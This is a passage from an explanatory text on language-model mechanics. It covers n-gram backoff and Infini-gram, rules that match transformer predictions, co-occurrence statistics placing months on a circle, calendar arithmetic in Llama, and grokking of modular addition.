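Another remedy is to back off to a shorter context. Thorsten Brants and colleagues described a very simple version, "stupid backoff", in 2007, and *The COUNT* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026) still uses it. If the corpus contains the context followed by the token, the score is the usual ratio of counts. If not, the program drops the first token of the context, looks again, and multiplies the result by 0.4. Say "the cat yawned" never occurs, but "cat" occurs 400 times and "yawned" follows it twice. The score for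 "yawned" is then 0.4 × 2/400 = 0.002. If "cat yawned" is missing too, the score is 0.4 × 0.4 × the overall frequency of "yawned". These scores don't add up to 1, so they aren't strictly probabilities.

Backing off predicts what follows "the kitten" by ignoring "the" and using whatever followed "kitten" elsewhere, but it never uses what the corpus contains about cats. Pereira's hidden word classes, which could distinguish Chomsky's sentence from its reversal, connect "kitten" with "cat" because words in the same class share parameters.

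### How far tables get

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built the largest n-gram model up to that time, from 5 trillion tokens of text. A table of all the counts would have been too large, since even a table of five-token sequences for 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes. They instead used a suffix array, a list of all the positions in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the occurrences of "the cat" are next to each other in this list, so a program can count them by finding only the first and last. Counting a sequence of any length takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

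Because length no longer matters, the model has no fixed n. To predict the next token, it finds the longest stretch of immediately preceding text that also occurs in the corpus, and uses the counts of what followed it there. Liu and colleagues tested the model with counts from a smaller collection of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped too much with the test texts. They scored a prediction as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5. It was right for 47% of tokens, compared with 29% for an ordinary model with n = 5 built from the same text.

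The matches behind these predictions were usually short, with a median length of six tokens. When at least 15 tokens matched, accuracy was above 75%. For more than half of all tokens, the matching text had only one continuation in the corpus, which was correct 75% of the time. The model was good at completing long words like "hippopotamus", stock phrases, and names such as "Trinity College", but poor at predictions that required factual knowledge, such as the first token of a name.

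So nearly half of next-token prediction on ordinary text can be pure lookup, which is more than critics of the "only correlations" view might like. But the score hides how badly the model does when it is wrong. If the corpus has only one continuation and the text goes on differently, the actual token has a probability of zero and the surprise is infinite. Liu and colleagues therefore do not report a loss for the table alone and mix its probabilities with those of a neural network:

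P = λ × P(table) + (1 − λ) × P(network)

Mixing in the 360-billion-token table lowered the loss of the largest Llama 2 from about 2.22 bits per token to 2.07. It also helped GPT-J, an older model trained on the same collection the table was built from, so GPT-J had not stored that collection completely. In preliminary experiments, the mixture did not help with writing text and sometimes did harm, because the table occasionally predicted an irrelevant token that sent the text off course.

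Magnusson and colleagues use the table at the network's input instead. Their program looks up the tokens that most often follow the last few words. It then averages the network's own lists of numbers for these tokens, weighted by the scores, and adds the result to the embedding before the first layer. With up to 797 gigabytes of counts, transformers of up to a billion parameters reached a loss that would otherwise have taken 46–89% more computation. This worked better than mixing probabilities at the output, plausibly because small networks normally spend a good part of their training learning such counts. The gains on tasks were smaller, equivalent to 6–56% more computation.

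### Rules that match a transformer's predictions

A table of counts might predict text well and still work quite differently from a network. Nguyen's main experiment compares the two by measuring how often some rule based on counts makes the same prediction as a transformer.

His rules use up to the last seven tokens. For each token, a rule either keeps it, ignores it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches anything. Given the context "the tired dog", one rule keeps all three words and uses the counts of what followed them in the training text. Another ignores "tired" and uses the counts of what followed "the dog". A third replaces "tired" with a wildcard and pools the counts of what followed "the tired dog", "the brown dog", "the furry dog" and so on. For seven tokens there are 378 rules.

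For every position in a new text, Nguyen calculated the probabilities from each rule and picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's, judged by the largest difference for any single token. The chosen rule and the transformer had the same top prediction in 79% of cases on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia.

The selection uses the transformer's own prediction, so the 79% figure doesn't show that a transformer is about 79% n-gram table. Suppose that after "the tired dog" one rule predicts "slept", another "barked" and a third "was". If the transformer predicts "barked", the second rule will probably be selected, and if it predicts "was", the third probably will be. A single backoff rule, fixed in advance and also using up to seven tokens, matched the transformer in only 57% of cases on TinyStories and 44% on Wikipedia.

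Nguyen acknowledges the problem, noting that with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each predicting that token with certainty, the match would be a meaningless 100%. But his rules also come close to the transformer's probabilities. On TinyStories, the largest difference in probability for any token averages 0.56 when rules can use one token of context, and 0.17 when they can use seven. He also trained five transformers on the same text in different orders. Where all five made similar predictions, some rule was usually close to them, even in rare contexts. Lucky selection alone doesn't easily explain this, because one rule had to fit all five networks.

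Still, he calls the result a description and not an explanation. An explanation would have to specify in advance which rule applies to which context, and why. Deciding that "dog" matters here and "tired" doesn't may be most of what predicting text requires, and the experiment leaves that decision to the transformer. Some of the winning rules also rest on only one or two passages in the training text, so they look more like coincidences of wording than anything a network would rely on.

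The match rate also barely depends on how good the network is. On Wikipedia, transformers with 160 million parameters predicted the next token correctly 50.0% of the time and those with 1.4 billion parameters did so 54.9% of the time, but the rules matched the predictions of both about 68% of the time. Nguyen thinks current models clearly go well beyond such rules, for instance when they write a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

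### Simple counts first

*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reported that, during training, the predictions of four language models first approached the raw frequencies of tokens, regardless of context, and then moved away from them.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested this with randomly generated text. They used Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved at many points in training. They generated one kind of text by drawing each token at random according to its overall frequency, and another by drawing each token according to how often it follows the previous one. Both kinds are nonsense that matches real text only in these short-range statistics. A network that used only token frequencies would do as well as possible on the first kind,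 whereas one that relied on grammar or topic would make confident wrong predictions.

The loss on both kinds of fake text fell steeply until somewhere between step 64 and step 256 of training. It then rose until about step 1,000, although the networks were still getting better at real text, and later fell again. Belrose and colleagues think the later fall happened because the networks were picking up the fake text's statistics from the prompt. This fits the evidence that, late in training, the loss was lower towards the end of a long fake passage than near its beginning.

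The derivation for "the cat" and "the kitten" suggests why a network learns token frequencies first. If the lists h(c) share a component across all contexts, every token in the corpus trains the parameters that go with it, and the best use of those parameters is to encode how frequent each token is overall. Parameters that matter only after "the cat" get useful corrections much less often. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found something like this component in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, which all encode token frequency along a single direction in their internal numbers. In Pythia, the direction was absent at the start of training and appeared within a few thousand steps. It is still there in the finished models, so they keep frequency information even after they have moved beyond simple counts.

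In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared the predictions of over 1,400 saved copies of models with those of n-gram tables for n = 1 to 5. They used real sentences that were not in the training data, and included two designs other than the transformer, Mamba and RWKV. In all three designs, the correlation with n = 1 peaked first during training, then n = 2, and so on. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell furthest in the largest models.

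Michaelov and colleagues then predicted the models' log-probabilities from three quantities: a word's frequency, its probability given the previous four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. At the peak, early in training, these accounted for 86–98% of the variation. The share later dropped, but never back below half. It dropped most in the largest models, which by then did better than small ones on standard tests.

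That is a lot of variation for three crude quantities to explain, but any good predictor of text would show some of it, because common words are more likely. People show a similar pattern. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) argues that short-range frequencies affect how long readers look at a word, but few people would conclude from this that readers look up frequencies in a table.

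A correlation with longer sequences can also come from frequency alone. The probability of "sat" after "the cat" splits into two parts,

log P(sat | the cat) = log P(sat) + extra

If "sat" makes up one token in 1,000 overall and 60% of tokens after "the cat", the extra term is log₂ 600, or 9.2 bits. A probe that picked up only log P(sat) would still predict the left-hand side fairly well across many words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) therefore trained a separate probe for each part. In both models, token frequency was the easiest to read, and the extra terms were much harder, especially for contexts of two tokens. The networks may hold this information in a form that simple probes miss, but a good fit to n-gram probabilities does not by itself prove that a network stores an n-gram table.

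The order also holds for individual predictions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens in context while training models of up to 6 billion parameters. For a typical token, the loss stayed flat, dropped within a short stretch of training, and then stayed flat again. The drop came at about the same time in independent runs, and it tended to come earlier for tokens that a short context is enough to predict than for those that need a long one. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) used count statistics for sequences of one, two and three tokens, taken before training, to predict when a model would acquire a new fact. The predictions were off by slightly less than a factor of two in training steps.

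Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar and found that they learned the most abstract, global regularities first and local dependencies later, with many overgeneralisations in between. This seems to conflict with the finding that models learn short contexts first. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, since overall token frequency is also a global regularity, and in both cases training moves from what holds everywhere to what holds only in particular contexts. Still, the experiment suggests that models do not learn short contexts first on every kind of data.

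*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that neural models of different designs and sizes, trained on different texts, mastered grammatical phenomena in much the same order, which was very different from the order for models that count five-token sequences. This is some evidence that the networks are not simply filling in an n-gram table from the short entries to the long ones, although a larger corpus improves both.

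## How counts place the months of the year on a circle

A language model represents each month of the year with a set of numbers. Plotted along two suitable directions, the twelve months lie on a circle in calendar order, with December next to January. Much the same circle comes out of a table of word counts from Wikipedia, without any neural network, so the circle doesn't by itself show that the model has learned that the year is a cycle. This makes it some of the best evidence for the view that language models only find correlations.

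### Pointwise mutual information

A raw count of how often two words occur near each other is of little use, because common words occur near everything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the count with what chance would produce:

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

P(i, j) is the probability that a random pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of each word alone. Suppose "July" makes up 1 in 10,000 of the words in such pairs and "beach" 1 in 20,000. By chance they would form 1 in 200 million pairs. If they really form 3 in 200 million, the ratio is 3 and the PMI is 1.10, using natural logarithms. Two unrelated words have a PMI of 0, and words that avoid each other have a negative one. (The 9.2 bits that "the cat" added to the log-probability of "sat" were also a PMI, in base 2.)

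A pair that never occurs has a PMI of minus infinity, which is awkward to calculate with. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, therefore use a close relative,

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)]

which always lies between −2 and 2. At a ratio of 1.5, the PMI is 0.41 and M is 0.40. At a ratio of 3, M is 1.00 instead of 1.10.

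### Word vectors as a compressed table

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers for a word, the same wherever the word occurs. The best-known program for making word vectors is word2vec, from 2013. It goes through a corpus, making the vectors of words that occur together more alike and those of unrelated words less alike. Word2vec doesn't calculate PMI, but in 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that its vectors converge to values that encode PMI if they can contain as many numbers as necessary. Multiplying two words' vectors number by number and adding up the products then gives the PMI of the pair, apart from a constant.

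The lists are far shorter than the vocabulary, so they cannot reproduce every entry in the table. In 2025, Dhruva Karkada and three other researchers worked out which parts of the table the lists keep. Any such symmetric table is a sum of components. Each component has a strength λ and a pattern v, which contains one number for each word, and it adds λ × v(i) × v(j) to the entry for words i and j. (The patterns are called eigenvectors and the strengths eigenvalues. Multiplying the table by a pattern gives the same pattern back, λ times as large.) Training with lists of length d approximately keeps the d strongest components and discards the rest. A word's list then contains its number from each of those patterns, multiplied by that pattern's √λ. This is close enough to what word2vec learns that Karkada and colleagues could skip the training and calculate the components directly. They used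 counts of word pairs up to 16 words apart in 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight.

### Four seasons on a square

A small table shows where a circle could come from. Let the entries for the four seasons depend only on how far apart they are in the year, with 1 for a season and itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0 for opposites:

| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
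| spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| autumn | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| winter | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying the table by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1 for the first row, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the second, −1 for the third and 0 for the fourth. The result equals the original pattern, so the pattern is a component with strength 1. The same arithmetic shows that (0, 1, 0, −1) is also a component with strength 1. These two patterns are a cosine and a sine sampled every quarter-turn. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has strength 2, and (1, −1, 1, −1) has strength 0.

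Each pattern must be scaled so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, which turns (1, 0, −1, 0) into (0.71, 0, −0.71, 0). Plotting the cosine component against the sine component puts spring at (0.71, 0), summer at (0, 0.71), autumn at (−0.71, 0) and winter at (0, −0.71). These points are the corners of a square, in the order of the year. The constant component adds the same 0.71 to every season's list, so it does not affect the shape. Each season now has three numbers, and multiplying two seasons' matching numbers and adding the products gives exactly their entry in the table. The sum is 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 0.5 for spring and summer, and 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 for spring and autumn.

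The square appears because each row of the table is the row above it, shifted by one place. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, and they prove that a table of any size with this property has sine and cosine waves as its components. With twelve months, the sine and cosine waves that repeat once a year place the months on a circle. Waves that repeat twice a year or more are weaker when the entries fall off exponentially with the interval between months. In three dimensions, these faster waves bend the circle into a saddle.

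Real text has approximately this symmetry. In the Wikipedia counts, the entry for two months depends mainly on the interval between them and decreases roughly exponentially as the interval grows. The entries for a month with itself do not fit this curve, but this has little effect, because adding the same amount to every entry on the diagonal raises all the strengths equally and does not change the patterns.

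### From Wikipedia to a language model

The word vectors calculated from Wikipedia do form the circle, except that "May" is out of place because it is also a verb. Karkada and colleagues left "May" out when choosing the directions to plot.

They then gave Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, prompts such as "The month of the year is July" and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The months form a circle there too, this time with "May" in its place. When the model is given only the word "May", the word is off the circle in every layer, but with the whole prompt the distortion fades from layer to layer. A word vector can't adjust to context this way because it is the same in every sentence.

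The same reasoning works for things that aren't cyclical. The years from 1700 to 2020 form an open, rippled curve, as the theory predicts for a line with two ends. The curve has small kinks at the two World Wars because Wikipedia contains so much text about them that the symmetry is slightly broken. For the 48 contiguous US states, a theoretical table in which co-occurrence depends only on distance on the map gives patterns that vary slowly across the country. Similar patterns appear in Wikipedia's word vectors and in Gemma.

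When a linear probe recovers places or dates from a language model, that is not evidence of anything beyond co-occurrence counts, at least not without a comparison with vectors made from counts alone. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a linear probe can recover latitude, longitude and historical dates from a language model's internal numbers. Karkada and colleagues show that a linear probe should be able to do this with word vectors too, since a few slow waves are enough to approximate a position, and they recover years from the Wikipedia vectors this way.

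The theory's proofs cover word vectors, not transformers, and its comparison with Gemma is mostly visual. Even for word vectors, the theory gets the relative sizes of the waves about right but usually gets their overall size wrong. Still, the circle, the open curve and the slow map patterns all follow from one assumption about counts, so the theory's match with them is unlikely to be a coincidence.

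### Deleting the months' own counts

The months can form a circle in the right order even when the table doesn't record how often they occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues showed this with a vocabulary of 25,000 words and lists of 1,000 numbers. They set the entry for every pair of months to 0, as if months occurred together only as often as chance predicts. They describe the test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, although in practice they edited the table. The products of the months' lists even came close to the original entries they had replaced.

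The four seasons can show how this is possible. Add the words "blossom", "beach", "harvest" and "ski" to the small table, and let each behave just like its season, with the same strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0 towards the seasons and towards the other new words. Now set all the entries between two seasons to 0. The three strongest components of this eight-word table have strengths of 3.24, 1.62 and 1.62, and together they give the following entries for the seasons:

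| Pair | Original entry | After deletion | From the three strongest components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a season and itself | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| neighbours | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| opposites | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The square reappears at two-thirds of its original size. Spring and summer get similar lists because they have similar relations to "blossom", "beach" and the other helper words. The remaining components have negative or zero strengths, and adding them would cancel the recovered values and restore the zeros. The recovery therefore depends on the lists being too short to reproduce the whole table. It improves with more helper words. With ten per season instead of one, the same calculation recovers 85% of the original entries.

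In the real data, the months and just ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. An older result on analogies, from a test that actually removed sentences, supports the same conclusion. Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues reported in 2020 that word vectors still complete "king is to man as queen is to woman" after all sentences containing both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen", are removed.

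Karkada and colleagues explain the recovery with a latent variable, a quantity that shapes the data without appearing in it. Here it is the time of year, t. Each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its probability rises and falls around that peak:

P(i | t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

The function g is highest at the peak and averages zero over the year. Suppose that, at any given time of year, words occur independently of one another. Then the probability of seeing i and j together at time t is the product of two such expressions. Averaged over the year, the terms with a single g vanish, and what remains is

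P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K is the average of the two g's multiplied together. K depends only on the gap between the peaks, so the symmetry now follows from the model and no longer has to be assumed. "Ski" and "December" co-occur because winter makes both likely. Every seasonal word contributes to the yearly wave, whose strength grows with the number of such words, whereas the experiment changed only 12 × 12 = 144 entries out of 625 million.

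This counts against the idea that such a system stores pairwise associations one by one. If the entry for June and July is deleted, a look-up table has nothing to return for that pair, while the word vectors return almost the original value. The vectors have only 25 million numbers to fit some 312 million distinct entries, and a shared cause such as the season lets them fit many entries with few numbers. They contain a position in the year for each word, and the associations follow from the positions, although the arithmetic can also fairly be described as approximate retrieval that fills in the missing entry from similar words.

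However, every number in those vectors came from counts of which words occur near which. The vectors were therefore learned only from correlations, yet they contain something like the time of year.

### Trees of concepts

Months and places vary continuously, but much of meaning is categorical. Narrow categories belong to broader ones, as robins do to birds and birds to animals, so they form a tree. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, measured the distance between words in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in such a tree, and found that average co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with that distance.

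Four words are again enough to work out the consequence. Suppose the entry is 1 for each word with itself, 0.5 for "bird" with "fish" and for "flower" with "tree", and 0.1 for an animal with a plant. The constant pattern is strongest, at 1.7. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) has strength 1.3 and separates animals from plants. The patterns (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) both have strength 0.5 and separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart prove that broad splits are also stronger than fine ones in larger trees of words. They compared this prediction with thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet. The leading components of word vectors matched it much better than they did with the words shuffled. So did the leading components of Gemma 2B's output matrix, which holds one row of numbers for each token. Gemma 2B is an earlier model than Gemma 2.

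Kiho Park and colleagues had explained the geometry differently, arguing that the direction that distinguishes birds from other animals should be at right angles to the one for animals in general, so that a model could change "bird" to "fish" without making the subject any less of an animal. Gemma's vectors have roughly this property. But Nava and Wyart also get it from vectors built only from the fitted exponential curve, so it isn't evidence that training arranged the directions for that purpose. They conclude that the arrangement "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their result shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern, but it doesn't show that usefulness played no part in a trained transformer. They also left out ambiguous words, where a transformer has the most to add.

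### The average over a corpus and the work on one text

A transformer recalculates its vectors in every layer, using the text it is given. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) tried to separate the part of this calculation that is the same across a corpus from the part that depends on the particular text.

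For each attention head, they averaged how much attention one token, such as "October", pays to each other token over up to two million tokens of web text. They call the resulting table a mean field, a term from physics. If P(s, t) is the average attention from token s to token t, and v(t) is what the head would pass on from the average vector of t, then the head's predicted contribution to the average vector of s is

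z(s) = Σ P(s, t) × v(t)

with the sum over all tokens t. Starting from the embeddings, they applied this rule and the model's own feed-forward parts layer after layer, without running the model on any text. They then compared the predicted average vectors of the 1,000 most frequent tokens with the real ones. They also tried a version with plain co-occurrence counts instead of average attention, and one in which each token passed through the network alone. A cosine of 1 means that the predicted and real vectors point in the same direction:

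| Prediction from | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| average attention | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| co-occurrence counts | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| the token alone | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Co-occurrence closes only about a third of the gap between the token alone and average attention in the first model, and about a quarter in the second. Its very poor result for Qwen may not mean much, since Adler and colleagues report a numerical instability in that model's first layer. So counts help predict the average vectors, but the table of average attention predicts them better, and that table summarizes what a trained model does as well as what the corpus contains. The predictions fit two Llama models less well, because averaging approximates their feed-forward parts poorly.

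Adler and colleagues tested what the averages leave out by replacing attention in Pythia models while the models predicted real text. At each position, the replacement used only which tokens were present and their corpus averages, ignoring the tokens' order. Up to about step 100 of training, this made almost no difference to the loss, although the loss had already fallen by more than four bits per token. Attention this early in training seems to do nothing that a corpus average couldn't do, which fits the finding that models learn simple counts first. From step 128, the replacement raised the loss, by an amount that kept growing until the end of training.

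When their attention is replaced, fully trained models of 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters have similar losses, but with their own attention the larger models do better. Most of the benefit of the extra parameters therefore seems to depend on context-specific work, which a theory of word vectors does not explain. The increase in loss after replacement is an imprecise measure of how much of a network's work is context-specific, because the replacement covered only the 1,000 most frequent tokens, about 65% of the text, and disrupted a mature network that had come to rely on its own attention.

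### Answering questions with the circle

A model could place the months on a circle without using it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, tested whether models use the circle by giving them prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month problems and 29 of 49 weekday problems right, and Mistral 7B got 125 and 31. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 10 month problems and 8 weekday problems right, about what guessing would achieve, so having the circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

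For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a probe that reads a month's position on the circle from the residual stream at the month's token. They changed this position to another month's and set everything else at that token to its average over all the prompts. If a model uses the circle, moving "January" to November's position in a question about five months later should push the answer from June towards April. In early layers, these changes shifted the answers almost as much as replacing all the numbers at that token with those from a prompt about the other month. The effect was clearest for weekdays. In Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle, even at points off the circle that no real prompt would produce.

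This is good evidence that later layers use the circle to identify the month or day in the question. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B computes the answer by addition, rather than by rotating the point around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. The sum forms in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, but a circle for the answer does not appear there until layers 22 to 25.

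The evidence for the 14 comes from moving internal numbers between prompts. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the residual stream from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. In the other direction, copying from the August question into an addition problem made it output 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Even for some questions that the model got wrong, such as the one about twenty months after October, the copied numbers often produced the right sum, here 30. The error must then have come from converting the sum to a month. The same 28 units in layer 18 add months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. (They represent the sum with sine and cosine waves too, but ones that repeat every 2, 5 or 10, not every 12.)

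It is also unclear whether the circle is continuous or just a ring of separate points. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts Monday a little towards Sunday, as if positions between two days stood for times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found shifts of at most 6.3 degrees in Llama-3.1-8B, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and a phrase like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a weekday halfway towards the next one barely changed the hour that the model predicted for a train, while moving it in a direction outside the plane of the ring changed the prediction by one or two hours. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the weekdays fell into seven clusters with nothing in between. The theory of co-occurrence does not predict anything between the clusters, because it covers only the positions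 of the seven words.

It doesn't explain how Llama gets 8 for August either. If the counts depend only on the interval between two months, they stay the same when every month is renamed as the next one, so they can't determine which month is first or eighth. Llama must have learned the numbering from something else in its corpus, perhaps from dates written as numbers.

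## A network that memorises clock arithmetic and then learns to compute it

A meeting that starts at 10 o'clock and lasts three hours ends at 1 o'clock. Mathematicians write this as 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12) and call it addition modulo 12, which means adding the numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 12. Any whole number p can replace 12, giving a clock numbered 0 to p − 1. In 2023, researchers examined the inner workings of a small transformer that had learned this addition for p = 113. It had first memorised its training examples and later switched to calculating the answers.

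The task is a good test of the storage reading because simple text statistics are almost useless for it. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. If a table of counts has no entry for "5 40 =", backing off to "40 =" doesn't help, because every answer follows "40 =" exactly once over all the sums. Co-occurrence doesn't help either, because each number occurs with each answer exactly as often as chance predicts, so the PMI of every such pair is 0. In a random sample of the sums, the counts are slightly uneven, but only by chance.

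### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers at OpenAI to fill in the gaps in tables of this kind. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 6 comes after 5. In their best-known experiment, they trained a network on half of the possible problems in division modulo 97. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps. It improved very little on the other half until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues named this delayed improvement grokking.

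Smaller training sets made the delay longer. In a task about combining rearrangements of five objects, when the training set held 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point increased the typical training time by 40–50%. The network failed to learn some formulas. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it had only memorised its examples by the end of training and could not fill in the gaps, even with 95% of the table to learn from. So the same design and training procedure can produce a network that only memorises examples for one formula, and one that learns to fill in the gaps for another.

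### The algorithm inside the network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a transformer computes addition modulo 113. Their transformer had a single layer with four attention heads and 512 feed-forward units. It trained on 30% of the sums, about 3,830, for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set). Accuracy on these sums soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the others stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

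The network turns numbers into angles. Its embedding for the number a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/p, and the frequency k is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle. The attention and feed-forward parts then combine the two inputs according to the school formulas for the sum of two angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

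sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last matrix holds cos(wc) and sin(wc) for every possible answer c. It gives each answer the score

cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. The highest score therefore goes to the c that equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of p. The network doesn't have to calculate a remainder separately, because angles that differ by a full turn have the same cosine.

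Take 5 + 4 with p = 7, where the answer should be 9 − 7 = 2. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their coordinates are (−0.22, −0.97) and (−0.90, −0.43). The formulas give

cosine of the sum: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sine of the sum: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

The point (−0.22, 0.97) is at 102.9°, which is where 2 is. These are the scores for all seven answers, with k = 1, with k = 2, and with both added together:

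| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| both | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The second frequency helps because its highest-scoring wrong answers are different. This matters much more with p = 113, where the answers next to the correct one would score 0.998 at k = 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no other answer scores above 2.6.

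### Removing the frequencies

A pattern of sines and cosines in a network could be a by-product, so Nanda and colleagues also tested the effect of deleting frequencies from the network's scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while deleting any of the others did no harm. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been making the predictions slightly worse.

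They ran a similar test on the feed-forward units. The final scores should depend on only ten directions in their output, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it from almost zero to 5.27 (in natural logarithms), which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units with formulas, each made of sines and cosines at a single frequency. This raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy.

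These results show what the network calculates, and the network still works when almost everything except that calculation is removed. If it had instead stored 3,830 separate sums, it would not depend on ten directions in this way.

### Three phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the trained network used, they could go back through the training run and measure two more losses. For the first, they kept only the part of the scores that comes from those frequencies, to see how well the algorithm would do alone. For the second, they removed that part and measured the loss on the training sums, to see how well the memorised answers would do alone.

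| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new sums | Algorithm alone | Memorised answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises |
| cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

Researchers call a part of a network that carries out a particular calculation a "circuit". The circuit for the algorithm grew steadily for 8,000 epochs while accuracy on new sums hardly changed, presumably because the memorised part was still adding wrong scores to sums the network had never seen. Accuracy improved suddenly when training removed that part. As Barez and colleagues point out, researchers usually derive measures of a circuit's growth from the finished network and then apply them to earlier copies, so Nanda and colleagues could not have predicted when the network would grok.

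### Why training replaces the stored answers

By epoch 1,400 the network had already memorised its training sums, so it is not obvious why training went on to change its method. The likely reason is weight decay, an addition to the loss that penalises large parameters:

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½ × (sum of the squares of all parameters)

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Even once the network's answers are correct, the prediction loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in them. If the right answer scores 5 points higher than each of the 112 others, softmax gives it a probability of 0.57, and a lead of 10 points gives it 0.995. But bigger leads usually need bigger parameters, which weight decay penalises. The sum of the prediction loss and the penalty is lowest for a method that gets large leads out of small parameters.

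*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that, once there are enough sums to learn, the algorithm needs a smaller sum of squared weights than memorising does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each memorised sum adds 1 to the sum of squares, while the algorithm adds 1,000 however many sums there are. Memorising 3,830 sums would then add 3,830, more than the algorithm, but memorising 500 would add only 500. The network memorises first because that is faster to learn. Gradient descent then lowers the total loss by strengthening the algorithm and weakening the memorised table.

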